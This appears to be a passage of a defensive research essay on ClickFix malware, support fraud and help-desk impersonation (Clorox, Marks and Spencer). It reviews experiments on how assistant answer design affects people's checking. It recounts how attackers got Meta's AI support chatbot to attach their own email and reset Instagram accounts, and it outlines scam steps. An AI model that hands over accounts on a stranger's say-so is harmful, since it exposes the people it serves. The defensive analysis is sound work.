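Infected computers probably hold some of the data needed to check whether victims were in the habit of pasting commands. Microsoft notes that Windows keeps a list of recent commands from the Run box, which investigators already use to reconstruct attacks. Terminal on a Mac usually keeps a history too. A victim who had never pasted a command before the malicious one had no such habit, but if dozens came before it, investigators could ask where those had come from. The records wouldn't cover people who had learned to follow assistants through menus and settings, and the Windows list doesn't go back very far.

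To test whether learned trust makes people run the command, researchers would need to compare victims with people who reached the same page and left without running it. Victims' records alone wouldn't be enough, because people who search for ChatGPT or Claude are likely to use assistants already, so many victims would be heavy users even if heavy use made no difference. OpenAI and Anthropic may know how long some of the visitors had been using their assistants, and security companies know whose computers were infected. They could combine these records with the users' consent. Only learned trust predicts that visitors with a longer record of successful help would be more likely to run the command.

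Attackers also have useful records. Microsoft found that some ClickFix pages report the status of each infection to a server or a channel on the messaging app Telegram. If police seized these records along with the visitor counts, researchers could work out what share of visitors each page had fooled. They could then compare pages that used an assistant's name with fake CAPTCHAs or counterfeit Apple guides that reached similar people. If the pages with the assistant's name fooled a larger share, that would show the name was persuasive, but not whether people had learned to trust the assistant by using it.

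Employers could test that more directly. Many already send staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. A company introducing an assistant in stages could randomly choose which staff get it first, wait several months, and then show everyone a harmless imitation of a malicious guide.

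## What support-desk fraud shows about obeying a helper

Criminals profited from people's willingness to follow a helper long before ChatGPT existed. In a technical-support scam, a criminal poses as support staff and tells a customer what to do. In help-desk impersonation, a criminal poses as an employee or customer and persuades a real support desk to do something, usually reset a password.

Both frauds are evidence about exploitation, the fourth link in the claim. They often happen over the phone, where victims see no numbered steps or boxes of code, so those victims can't be obeying the instructions because they look like an assistant's answer.

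### How a technical-support scam works

A typical scam begins when a message fills the victim's screen with a virus warning and a number to call. Waiting seems dangerous, so someone who would normally ask a friend feels there is no time to do so.

The person who answers claims to work for Microsoft or another familiar company and offers to help. Many people are wary of strangers who phone them, but here the victim made the call. The scammer also stays on the line, which leaves the victim little chance to ask anyone else.

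The scammer then asks the victim to take some small, harmless steps. One might be to open Event Viewer, a Windows program that lists errors, and read a few of them out. Healthy computers record plenty of errors, so the victim finds what the scammer predicted. The scammer chose this test knowing how it would turn out, but the victim feels they have checked the claim. Participants in the experiment by Lit and colleagues were misled in a similar way when they trusted a chatbot more because its directions through the menus worked.

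Next, the scammer asks the victim to install a remote-access program, which real support staff also use. Checking anything on that computer is then nearly useless, because the scammer can change what appears on the screen, including a bank balance.

The last step is payment, often by a method that is hard to reverse. Cases involving cryptocurrency made up 57% of losses to support fraud in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. Some criminals send a courier to collect cash or gold. The FBI received about 725 such complaints, with an average loss of roughly $430,000, though in some the criminal had posed as a government official.

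### Who loses money

People who reported support fraud lost $2.13 billion to it in 2025, more than twice the $925 million lost in 2023. Only investment fraud and business email compromise, in which criminals typically trick companies into sending them money, cost more. Complaints rose much less, from 37,560 to 47,794, so most of the increase came from the average loss, which rose from about $24,600 to about $44,700.

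| Age | Complaints in 2025 | Total losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 405 | $2 million | $5,750 |
| 20–29 | 3,045 | $46 million | $15,000 |
| 30–39 | 4,864 | $119 million | $24,500 |
| 40–49 | 5,182 | $261 million | $50,400 |
| 50–59 | 5,512 | $283 million | $51,400 |
| 60 and over | 21,333 | $1,041 million | $48,800 |

About 7,500 people gave no age. Of those who did, more than half were 60 or over, but people in their forties and fifties lost slightly more on average. These figures don't show which age group is easiest to fool, because they cover only people who complained and because people with more savings can lose more.

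The pattern also changed in 2025, when losses among people aged 60 and over grew by only 6% while losses among everyone else more than doubled, from $482 million to $1.09 billion. The stereotype of the elderly victim doesn't fit this latest increase well.

### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

Psychologists use the term "foot-in-the-door technique" for making a small request to win agreement to a larger one. In the classic test, from 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser phoned women in California and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in their homes listing the household products there. The request was accepted by 22% of the women who had received no earlier call, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap for the same caller three days before.

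In their second experiment, a different person made the larger request, to put up a big, ugly road-safety sign in the front garden. Only 17% of people with no earlier request agreed, compared with at least 47% of those who had agreed to a small favour. Going along with one person made people more likely to go along with another, which resembles the carry-over that the claim about assistants depends on. But both requests were for favours, whereas someone who follows an assistant is receiving help. Later experiments have also tended to find smaller effects.

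Scams probably make some use of this, but the order of the steps doesn't prove it. Suppose 10 of every 100 people who call a scammer would obey almost anything, and the other 90 would hang up at the first odd request. All 10 who opened Event Viewer would go on to pay, even though opening it had changed nobody's mind. The small steps would still help the scammer find those 10 quickly.

Being defrauded once doesn't reliably protect people from being defrauded again. In 2025, the FBI received 10,516 complaints about cryptocurrency recovery scams, in which someone offers to get back money the victim has already lost. These victims had good reason to distrust strangers offering help, but they were desperate, and the new helper may have seemed nothing like the first scammer.

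### The Clorox calls

In August 2023, hackers broke into the network of Clorox, an American maker of bleach and other household products. Clorox is suing Cognizant, the contractor that ran its IT help desk, for $380 million. Its allegations rest partly on recordings of help-desk calls, and The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* goes through them one by one.

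According to Clorox, a caller asked the help desk for a new password for an employee's account with Okta, a login service. The agent told the caller to connect to Clorox's private network. The caller said they had no password for that either, so the agent reset both. The caller then said the employee's multi-factor authentication wasn't working, and the agent reset that too. Multi-factor authentication requires extra proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, and is meant to keep out a thief who has only a password.

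In further calls that day, the hacker got the desk to repeat some of these resets and to change the phone number that received the employee's login codes. The hacker then used what they had learned inside the network to pick a second employee, who worked in IT security, and got into that account with two more calls. Clorox noticed the intrusion after three hours, but still had to shut down its systems and process orders by hand.

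Clorox alleges that nobody at the desk verified who was calling. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) sets out the rules the agents should have followed. They had to send callers to an automated tool called MyID or, if it wasn't available, ask for the employee's MyID username and manager's name. After any reset, they had to email both the employee and the manager. According to the complaint, as quoted by CISO2CISO, the head of the desk had confirmed that staff knew the new rules, with the words "Educated the team".

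Cognizant blames Clorox. Its spokesman Jeff DeMarrais told CRN that Clorox had an "inept internal cybersecurity system" and had hired Cognizant only for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it "reasonably performed". He didn't deny in that statement that agents reset the passwords without checking. A few phone calls shouldn't be enough to paralyse a large company, but that doesn't excuse the agents if they ignored the rules. Atkins (2026) reports in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* that in March 2026 a judge threw out a claim of intentional misrepresentation and let most of the case continue, without establishing that the allegations are true.

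If they are true, the foot-in-the-door technique explains little here. The hacker's first request was already for a password, and the agent granted it.

### The Marks and Spencer attack

Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks and Spencer, told MPs that hackers had got into the company's systems on 17 April 2025 by impersonating someone, and that the company had discovered them two days later. He estimated the lost profit at £300 million before any insurance payments.

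Norman told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the impersonation was sophisticated (*Oral evidence*, 2025). He said the attackers "appeared as an individual, with their details", rather than simply turning up and asking for a new password. A third party was also involved. Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at Huntress, gives a blunter account in Computer Weekly. He says the attackers only phoned an outside service desk, pretended to be an employee and asked for a password reset.

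Both men have an interest in their version. A chairman would rather say that a sophisticated attacker fooled his company, and a security company sells protection against ordinary attacks. But the accounts are compatible, because an ordinary phone call is much more convincing when the caller knows the employee's details.

If the caller already had the right details, asking for the manager's name might not have stopped them. Clorox's rules could have kept out a caller who knew nothing, but a manager's name is often easy to find online, and a prepared attacker would look it up.

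### Why a help desk might skip the check

Help desks are under pressure to keep callers happy and close requests quickly, according to BeyondMachines' *Clorox sues Cognizant over 2023 cyberattack*. This is a commentator's general remark, and it doesn't show that Cognizant's agents had speed targets. But such targets could plausibly lead agents to skip identity checks.

Nearly everyone who calls a company's help desk works there. An agent who turns away a real employee immediately hears from an angry caller and perhaps a supervisor, while an agent who lets in a thief is thanked and closes the request quickly. The agent's daily experience therefore rewards skipping the identity check, and most of the loss falls on the company that owns the network.

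Honest callers are also hard to tell from thieves. Someone who has lost their phone and forgotten their password can't receive a code or log in to prove who they are, and neither can a thief. An agent whose job is to help locked-out customers has to treat it as normal when a caller can't prove their identity, even though that is also the best warning sign available.

Attackers can keep calling until they reach an agent who skips the check. If agents skip it on 5% of calls, an attacker who makes 20 calls has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once, assuming that the calls are independent and nobody raises the alarm after a failed one. Norman made a similar point to MPs, that an attacker needs to be lucky with only one of his 50,000 staff and contractors.

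### When the helper is a chatbot

In March 2026, Meta introduced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could help people recover their accounts. Meta promoted it as a way to prevent account takeovers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Within weeks, attackers were using it to steal accounts.

Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, quotes a description of the method from a video that circulated online. The attacker disguised their location to appear near the account's owner, then asked the assistant to add a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a code to that address. The attacker typed the code into the chat and got a button for resetting the password.

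The code proved only that the attacker could read their own email. Any thief with an email address could pass this apparent identity check, so q was zero in the earlier formula.

Attackers probably took over 20,225 Instagram accounts this way, Roth (2026) reports in *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta's AI chatbot*, citing a notice that Meta filed with the state of Maine. The takeovers lasted from April 17 to May 31, according to All About Cookies. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that accounts belonging to the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force briefly displayed pro-Iranian images.

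A Meta spokesman said on June 1 that the company had fixed the problem. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and people in the channels where the method spread claimed that it still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Some of those users may have lost their accounts earlier and only just noticed, and people selling stolen accounts have a reason to claim that the method still works.

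Meta blamed a bug. Schneier thinks the problem is more fundamental, because attackers will find other ways to manipulate language models and nobody can block all of them at once. He may well be right about language models in general, but this attack needed no clever persuasion. A simple rule in the software behind the assistant would have stopped it by allowing codes to be sent only to an address or phone number already on the account.

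In this attack, the assistant followed a stranger's instructions and the account owners did nothing wrong, so it doesn't show that using assistants makes people more deferential. But it shows that software replacing a help desk can have the same weakness, and can repeat one mistake thousands of times. The Clorox hacker, by contrast, made several phone calls to get into two accounts.

### False support numbers in AI answers

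A wrong answer from an AI system can also lead people to a phone scammer. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026), based on reporting by Wired, describes how this happens. Someone searches Google for a company's phone number, and the AI Overview, a summary shown above the search results, gives a scammer's number instead. The scammer answers, pretends to work for the company, and asks for personal or payment details.

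Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* recounts two cases. Alex Rivlin wanted to book a shuttle for a Royal Caribbean cruise and got a false customer service number from an AI Overview. Another person sought support from Swiggy Instamart, an Indian delivery service, and a supposed agent asked them to share their screen and then accept a request for money. The caller later learned that Swiggy Instamart has no support line, only a chat.

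The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025) records that scammers got false phone numbers into OpenAI's answers as well as Google's, though the entry is an AI-generated summary. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* reports a test by Seer Interactive, a marketing agency. A wrong number isn't necessarily a scammer's, so the 36% figure is better evidence of how often assistants make mistakes than of how often people lose money.

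Criminals used the same trick with ordinary search advertisements. Gus Carcione, a 75-year-old in California, noticed an odd charge for Amazon Prime, searched Google for Amazon's phone number and reached a scammer, according to *How Online Searches Fuel Tech Support Scams* by AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told AARP that people looking for a support number are in a hurry and scan for the first one they see. If so, these callers would have called the top number whether or not an AI had supplied it.

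An AI answer could be worse than an advertisement. A page of search results gives even a hurried reader several phone numbers to compare, while an AI summary may give only one, with no label marking it as paid. To test whether this makes people more likely to call a scammer, researchers could show the same false number in an AI answer, an advertisement and an ordinary search result.

### Whether assistants have made support fraud worse

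Losses to support fraud more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, while chat assistants were spreading quickly, but other frauds grew at a similar pace. Losses to criminals posing as government officials also doubled, from $394 million to $798 million, and many of those criminals rely on threats rather than offers of help. Losses to investment fraud rose by 89%. Something that affects many kinds of fraud, such as better-organised criminals or easier payment in cryptocurrency, is a more likely explanation than a new habit of obeying helpers.

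Only 574 of the 47,794 complaints about support fraud in 2025, or 1.2%, mentioned AI. This is weak evidence against the claim, because victims often don't know when criminals use AI, and people who complain about a phone call may not think to mention that they found the number through a chatbot. The FBI could find out how often this happens by asking everyone who reports support fraud where they got the number.

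The frauds show that people will obey a stranger who seems to be helping. Someone who calls a fake Microsoft number has usually never spoken to the person who answers. Default trust and impersonation explain this well, and learned trust explains it only if the victim had learned to trust the real Microsoft. Attackers who put malicious commands in a ChatGPT conversation could be exploiting the same willingness to accept help. If so, ClickFix victims might have obeyed a convincing human just as readily.

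### Calling back on a known number

The best-known remedy is to end the conversation and call back on a number from a trusted source. If a caller claims to be from the bank, the customer can hang up and call the number printed on their card. A help desk can phone the employee on the number in the company's records before it resets anything. Calling back doesn't depend on what the caller knows, unlike asking for the manager's name.

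After the attacks on Marks and Spencer and other retailers, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to tighten their help-desk procedures, according to *Social engineering cyberattacks target UK retailers* (2025). The cases above show how attackers could get past different checks:

| Check | How an attacker could get past it |
|---|---|
| Asking for the manager's name and a username | Finding out the answers before calling |
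| Sending a code to an address the caller supplies | Supplying their own address, as in the Meta attack |
| Calling the employee on the number in company records | Getting the desk to change that number first |
| Emailing the employee and the manager after a reset | Finishing before anyone reads the email |
| Hanging up and calling the company | Planting a false number where the customer will look |

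The Clorox calls show why the order matters. A call to the employee's recorded number before the first reset would probably have reached the real employee, who could have said they hadn't asked for anything. Once the desk had changed the number for login codes, any check using that number would have reached the hacker. A help desk should therefore treat a request to change a phone number as at least as dangerous as a request for a password, and confirm it through the old number or the manager.

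The emails required by Clorox's rules wouldn't have blocked the first reset, but they might have limited the damage. The hacker could perhaps have intercepted the employee's copy, but the manager's would have been harder to intercept. A manager who read it promptly could have raised the alarm before the hacker moved on to the second employee.

A customer's safety depends largely on where they get the company's phone number. Tom's Guide's *I almost got scammed by AI Overviews* sensibly advises readers to take it from the company's official website. It also suggests running a second search on any number before calling. That search could turn up complaints about a known scam, but a new number won't have any yet, and a number that a scammer has planted on several pages will seem to have several sources. Someone who hangs up on a suspicious caller and then asks a chatbot for the bank's number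 could end up talking to another criminal.

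## Assistant designs that make checking part of the task

Calling back on a known number protects only people who remember to do it, and someone in a hurry often won't. *Conditioned-safe Ceremonies and a User Study of an Application to Web Authentication* (Karlof, Tygar and Wagner, 2009) proposes designing routines in which people's habits protect them, since people will act by habit anyway.

An assistant could apply the same idea to its answers. If months of help can teach people to paste commands unchecked, writing the answers differently might teach them over time to look things up first.

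### Routines in which the habit is safe

Security researchers use the word ceremony for a procedure that includes people as well as computers, such as logging in to a bank. Karlof, Tygar and Wagner borrowed several ideas for their ceremonies from research on human error. One was the forcing function, which stops a person from continuing until they complete a critical step. Another was defence in depth, which means having several protections in case one fails. They also used people's tendency to follow simple rules, such as "when this box appears, click OK", instead of thinking each case through. A good ceremony therefore teaches rules that are safe to follow without thinking.

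They applied this to websites that recognise a customer's computer. The customer has to register each new computer, and many sites handled this with challenge questions, such as the name of a favourite teacher. A thief could put up a copy of the site and ask the same questions. The customer would probably answer, because the real site requires the same action that gives away the account.

The alternative was to email the customer a link that works only once. Clicking the link sends it to the real site, and no one else can use it afterward. A thief therefore has to persuade the customer to do something else with it, such as forward the email. This should get harder as clicking the link becomes more automatic.

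*A User Study Design for Comparing the Security of Registration Protocols*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes a plan to test this on about 200 people. Participants would think the study was about predicting which films would earn the most. They would log in from their own computers over seven days and could earn up to $41. The money would appear to build up in their accounts so that they had something to lose. One group would register with challenge questions and four with emailed links.

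After the fifth prediction, each participant's next login led to a simulated attack. The challenge-question group saw the familiar questions without the usual warnings. The email groups saw a page claiming that the registration system had problems and telling them to paste the link into a box or forward the email instead of clicking the link. The study of 200 participants found email registration significantly more secure than challenge questions.

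This evidence is unusually realistic because the researchers deceived participants and worked outside the laboratory. But the groups faced different attacks, so the comparison alone doesn't show how much the habit of clicking registration links helped. A request to forward a registration email is odd enough to put off some people who don't have the habit. For ethical reasons, the researchers also ruled out persuading participants to install malware, which they described as a typically effective attack. ClickFix does this, and the habit doesn't protect against it.

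The habit could do harm elsewhere, since someone who clicks emailed links without thinking is an easier target for phishing. Radke, Boyd and colleagues point out in *Ceremony Analysis* that a procedure can be secure in one context and insecure in a slightly different one. Their example is Opera Mini, a phone browser that displayed the same padlock other browsers used for a connection nobody in between could read, although Opera's own servers decrypted the traffic. The padlock misled people who had sensibly learned to look for one.

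### Two answers to one request

By this standard, the usual answer to the person with the full disk has the same flaw as challenge questions. The assistant asks them to paste a command, and so does the thief. Here are two invented answers to the same request:

| | Bare answer | Checking answer |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Open Terminal and paste `rm -rf ~/Library/Caches/*` | Open System Settings, then General, then Storage, and see what takes up the most space. Looking at this screen changes nothing. |
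| What will change | This clears out junk files. | Delete only files you recognise. Deleting a video removes it from this Mac, so copy it to another disk first if you want to keep it. |
| Independent source | – | Apple has its own guide. Type support.apple.com into your browser and search for "storage". |
| When to stop | – | Stop if any page, message or caller tells you to paste a command. You don't need one for this job. |

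The command in the bare answer deletes temporary files that apps keep, and usually does little harm. Without the seven characters "Caches/", it would also try to delete the user's mail, settings and saved app data. A beginner would probably not notice the difference.

The most useful feature of the checking answer is that it recommends built-in settings over commands. Someone who has solved ten storage problems this way has practised opening Settings, so a thief who wants them to run a command has to ask for something unfamiliar. Ohio State's rule against pasting commands would also become useful again, because legitimate requests to paste one would be rare. But using Settings doesn't prevent every attack, since much of the harmful advice in the experiment by Lit and colleagues concerned ordinary Windows settings.

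When a job does need a command, the assistant could start with one that only reports information. For example, `du -sh ~/Library/Caches` shows how much space the temporary files take up. If they take up almost none, the user learns that deleting them is pointless. However, a beginner has to trust the assistant that this command changes nothing, and phone scammers who ask people to open Event Viewer also start with something harmless. Starting this way is therefore better at catching an assistant's honest mistakes than at catching fraud.

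### When the attacker leaves out the checks

An attacker can copy the checking answer and leave out the last two rows. Karlof and colleagues saw the same problem with the warnings on registration pages, which a real site can display but which "will likely be absent during an attack". A check that appears only on the assistant's page can't protect someone reading the attacker's copy, so the habit of checking helps only if the user starts the check without a prompt or notices that the prompt is missing.

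Some people do notice when sources are missing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions using an AI system that linked to sources in only half its answers. Afterwards, 29 people (about 9%) wrote that they had gone against the system when it gave no sources, and one called their absence "a red flag". Others may have done the same without mentioning it. However, participants saw answers with and without links within the same quarter of an hour. Someone who lands on a malicious page weeks after last using an assistant has no such contrast to alert them.

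Whether people check an answer without being prompted depends on what they consider a reason to check. In the interviews for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), one participant said they verified answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear", and another relied on gut instinct. Eleven percent said they didn't verify answers at all. Checking only what looks wrong is a poor defense against a page that a thief has designed to look legitimate.

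A rule about actions should work better. For example, users could look up the task on Apple's site whenever they're asked to paste a command or type the Mac's password. They would do this whether or not they were suspicious, and regardless of who wrote the page. The rule would also keep the number of checks manageable. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which almost 90% of the utterances in information-seeking conversations contained claims worth checking, which is more than anyone will check.

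An assistant could teach this rule by having users practise it. Before giving a command, it could ask the user to find Apple's page on the problem and report what it recommends. An attacker would leave this step out, but a user who had typed Apple's address ten times might type it again without being asked. This is speculative, but it follows the logic of Karlof and colleagues more closely than a printed reminder does.

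Attackers can also include a fake check. Some of the malicious shared chats on Claude's site posed as Apple Support guides, and an attacker could easily add a link to a fake Apple page as the "independent source". So in the checking answer, the assistant tells the user to type Apple's web address and doesn't supply a link.

*URL Inspection Tasks* (Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence for emails that contain links. Users get small challenges that they can solve only by interacting with a link's address and understanding it. If the email program sets the challenge, the attacker can't leave it out. But the challenges are loosely inspired by CAPTCHAs, which ClickFix pages already imitate, so people who get used to the challenges might become less suspicious of a strange test on a malicious page.

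### Why an explanation is not a check

An answer that explains what will change helps a user avoid deleting a video by mistake. The explanation doesn't show that the answer is honest, because an attacker can write one too. The malicious chat in the Huntress case included an assurance that the command wouldn't affect readers' personal data.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) measured how much people trust wrong answers that come with plausible explanations. They showed 205 people an AI system's answers to 40 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. Thirty of the answers were wrong, and a language model had written a plausible explanation for every answer. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason for it.

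People based their trust mainly on the explanation about 65% of the time. Their average trust was then 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. When they relied on their own knowledge instead, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. The explanations barely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Knowing something about the subject helped a good deal, but a beginner reading a Terminal command has only the explanation to go on.

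These are ratings, and averages around 4.5 are only slightly above the middle of the scale, so they don't show that people would have acted on the wrong answers. The researchers also discarded the least convincing explanations before the study. An attacker would do the same, so the result represents attacks fairly well, but it is a poor guide to an assistant's ordinary mistakes.

The most persuasive explanations tended to combine citations or statistics with a neutral tone. Unfortunately, careful assistants also write this way. The checking answer mentions Apple's guide, and the same mention could make a malicious copy more convincing to anyone who doesn't open the guide.

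Fan and colleagues also found that participants' trust in each answer depended mainly on the explanation they were looking at, and little on earlier answers. This is weak evidence against the learned-trust explanation, at least within a 45-minute session.

Explanations also affected what people did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Adding an explanation to a bare answer raised the share of people who followed it from 67% to 78% when it was right, and from 78% to 83% when it was wrong. (The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible.)

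Three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million. Simple arithmetic or careful reading could have refuted these answers, yet people still followed them 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent.

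### Making people think before they follow

If people don't examine explanations closely, a designer can try to make them think before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI that identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time helped them.

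Some participants saw the system's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. When the system picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the other three designs. The researchers found no significant difference between those three.

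On questions where the system was wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who saw its suggestion immediately did so only 8% of the time. Designs that forced people to think raised this to 27%, recovering less than half of the lost accuracy. Across all questions, the forcing designs made no detectable difference to accuracy.

The person with the full disk can look at the Storage screen and work out what is filling the disk before they ask for help, even though they can't choose a Terminal command on their own. If the screen shows mostly videos and the assistant recommends deleting system files, they have a reason to stop.

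Other designs change the advice instead of the user's task. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult logic questions and two photographs of jars of beans or sweets to count. Everyone answered first, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and could change their answer. Some saw the ordinary advice. For others, the advice carried a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information", had its uncertain words highlighted, or left out the final answer, so that they had to work it out from the reasoning.

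The table shows how these designs changed the share of people who followed wrong and right advice. The figures from Bo and colleagues cover only the logic questions where the advice disagreed with the person's first answer.

| Design | Followed wrong advice | Followed right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Three forcing designs (Buçinca and colleagues) | 64% → 48% | – |
| Sources added to a bare answer (Kim and colleagues) | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% |
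| Disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | 56% → 44% | 66% → 71% |
| Uncertain words highlighted (Bo and colleagues) | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% |
| Final answer left out (Bo and colleagues) | 56% → 37% | 66% → 58% |

Every design reduced overreliance, but people still followed wrong advice at least 37% of the time. The tasks differed too much to rank the designs across experiments. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting and leaving out the answer seem to have made people warier of all advice, although the declines in following right advice could be due to chance. The disclaimer did better on the logic questions, but it didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad when they estimated the contents of jars.

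Whether general wariness is good depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Someone who rejects a sound storage tip goes without a few gigabytes of space for a while, but someone who accepts a malicious one may have their passwords stolen. A design that makes people somewhat too suspicious of commands could be worthwhile, even if it would be annoying in a conversation about recipes.

Sources helped in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the system was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. People who click may be more careful, so the links may not account for all of the difference. The links also led to real, mostly accurate pages even when the system's answer was wrong, whereas an attacker would choose very different pages.

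### Telling users how sure the assistant is

An assistant could also say when it is unsure, so that users know where to focus their checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well.

In one experiment, 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on half of them. Participants could click the links in its answers or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty scores, while others saw a score for the whole answer, each step in the reasoning, or each word.

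The scores for each step made people check less. They clicked on links for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group without scores. One participant said they hadn't verified anything because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information. Scores for individual words made people agree with the model more often, and none of the displays improved accuracy. The model was often overconfident, so better scores might have helped more, but the experiment shows that people can end up relying on a display meant to encourage checking instead of doing the checking themselves.

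Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found a possible reason when they interviewed eight people about confidence labels. One said that if a chatbot was very confident, it must have double-checked its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Others thought a confidence percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, how much of it was accurate, or how closely it matched its source.

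The same researchers showed 5,151 American adults an example of a chatbot conversation, with or without confidence labels and sources. The labels and sources had small effects on how much people trusted the chatbot, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether its answer was right. But victims of a malicious command may not find out that it was malicious until their money is gone, and a thief can add a "high confidence" label to any page.

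### Whether the checking carries over

The most important result for the claim about assistants would be what people do later, when someone else gives the instructions. The experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, Bo and colleagues, and Villavicencio and colleagues didn't measure this. Participants typically spent less than half an hour on each experiment and dealt with the same AI system or the same kind of advice throughout.

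Karlof and colleagues came closer by simulating an attack on people who had been using a routine for several days. But the attack used the real site's address, so it tested whether people keep a safe habit when faced with an imitation of the same site, not whether they apply it to unfamiliar sites.

Bo and colleagues found that more frequent chatbot users thought the advice was more accurate and helpful, but weren't detectably more likely to follow it. This is limited evidence about longer experience, because it is only a correlation and everyone had answered the questions alone first, which may have made even heavy users more careful than usual.

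The habit of checking might carry over to pages that look like the assistant's, as inattention does. It might also never form if the assistant always supplies the warnings and sources, because users may come to think of checking as the assistant's job, like the person who thought that a confident chatbot had already done it. The workplace trial suggested earlier, which ends with a harmless imitation of a malicious guide, could distinguish these possibilities by first giving different staff bare answers, answers with printed checks, or answers that required them to look something up. If habit protects people, those who had practised looking things up should be the most likely to do so again.

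### Delay, annoyance and warnings that people skip

Even a short delay is expensive if it applies to every answer. With the earlier example figures, a 30-second wait costs the user 12 cents and is worthwhile only if more than about one instruction in 21,000 is harmful. Commands from unfamiliar web pages could well be harmful that often, but a good assistant's answers as a whole probably aren't.

People also dislike being slowed down. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants found the forcing designs more complex. Across all the designs, the participants who trusted and liked the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. All three of Bo and colleagues' changes to the advice made people rate it as less helpful. Leaving out the final answer also nearly doubled the relative time people spent on advice about the jars. It made them less likely to move towards bad advice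 (57%, down from 85%), but also less likely to move towards good advice (67%, down from 91%).

Extra steps meant to make people check an AI's answer can confuse them if badly designed. *VArify* (2026) describes a tool for food scientists that shows the evidence behind an AI answer before the answer itself. One participant examined the evidence first, as the designers had hoped. Another found the sequence confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the button that revealed the answer. The tool also showed a language model's summary of the evidence, which could distort the evidence and mislead a user who was trying to check the answer.

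Gentler interventions avoid some of these drawbacks. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that writers relied less on an AI system after learning that it might have values of its own. Telling them this didn't interrupt their work, but doubts about an assistant's values may not make people more careful with a command that seems unrelated to values.

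A disclaimer takes even less effort, and it was the only design that significantly improved how well people chose between good and bad advice on the logic questions in the experiment by Bo and colleagues. But each participant saw it no more than four times, and the researchers suspect that its effect would fade as people got used to it. They suggest showing it only when errors are especially likely. If the last row of the checking answer appeared under every reply, people would probably stop reading it, as students seem to have done with the unchanging permission screens in the app-store experiment. An assistant should save that row for jobs where a thief might plausibly ask for a command or a password.

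Companies that make assistants have little commercial reason to accept these drawbacks, because users notice slower answers immediately but never find out about the thefts they avoided. Preferring built-in settings is the easiest of these changes to justify, because it can make the answer simpler for a beginner as well as safer.

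## Protections outside the conversation

An attacker who copies an assistant's answer can leave out its checks, but checks built into the Mac, the assistant's website or Google's advertising system are harder to avoid. Some protect even people who would follow any instruction.

### Apple's alert for pasted commands

Since macOS 26.4 came out in March 2026, some people who paste a command into Terminal have seen an alert headed "Possible malware, Paste blocked". Below the heading, they read that their Mac is unharmed and that scammers often use websites, chat agents, apps, files or phone calls to get people to paste such commands, according to MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS*.

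At first, nobody outside Apple was sure what triggered the macOS Terminal warning about pasted commands. Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning* noted that some users had pasted commands from the internet without seeing the warning. In June, Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* explained that it appears when someone who doesn't regularly use Terminal pastes a command copied from somewhere like a website, chat agent, messaging app or email app.

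The alert depends on where the text came from and how the person has used Terminal, not on what the command would do. Even the words "hello world" can trigger it, according to *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, acodega's technical analysis of the feature. Despite its heading, the alert doesn't mean that the Mac has found anything wrong with the command, so the person with the full disk could get the same alert for ChatGPT's harmless line as for a thief's.

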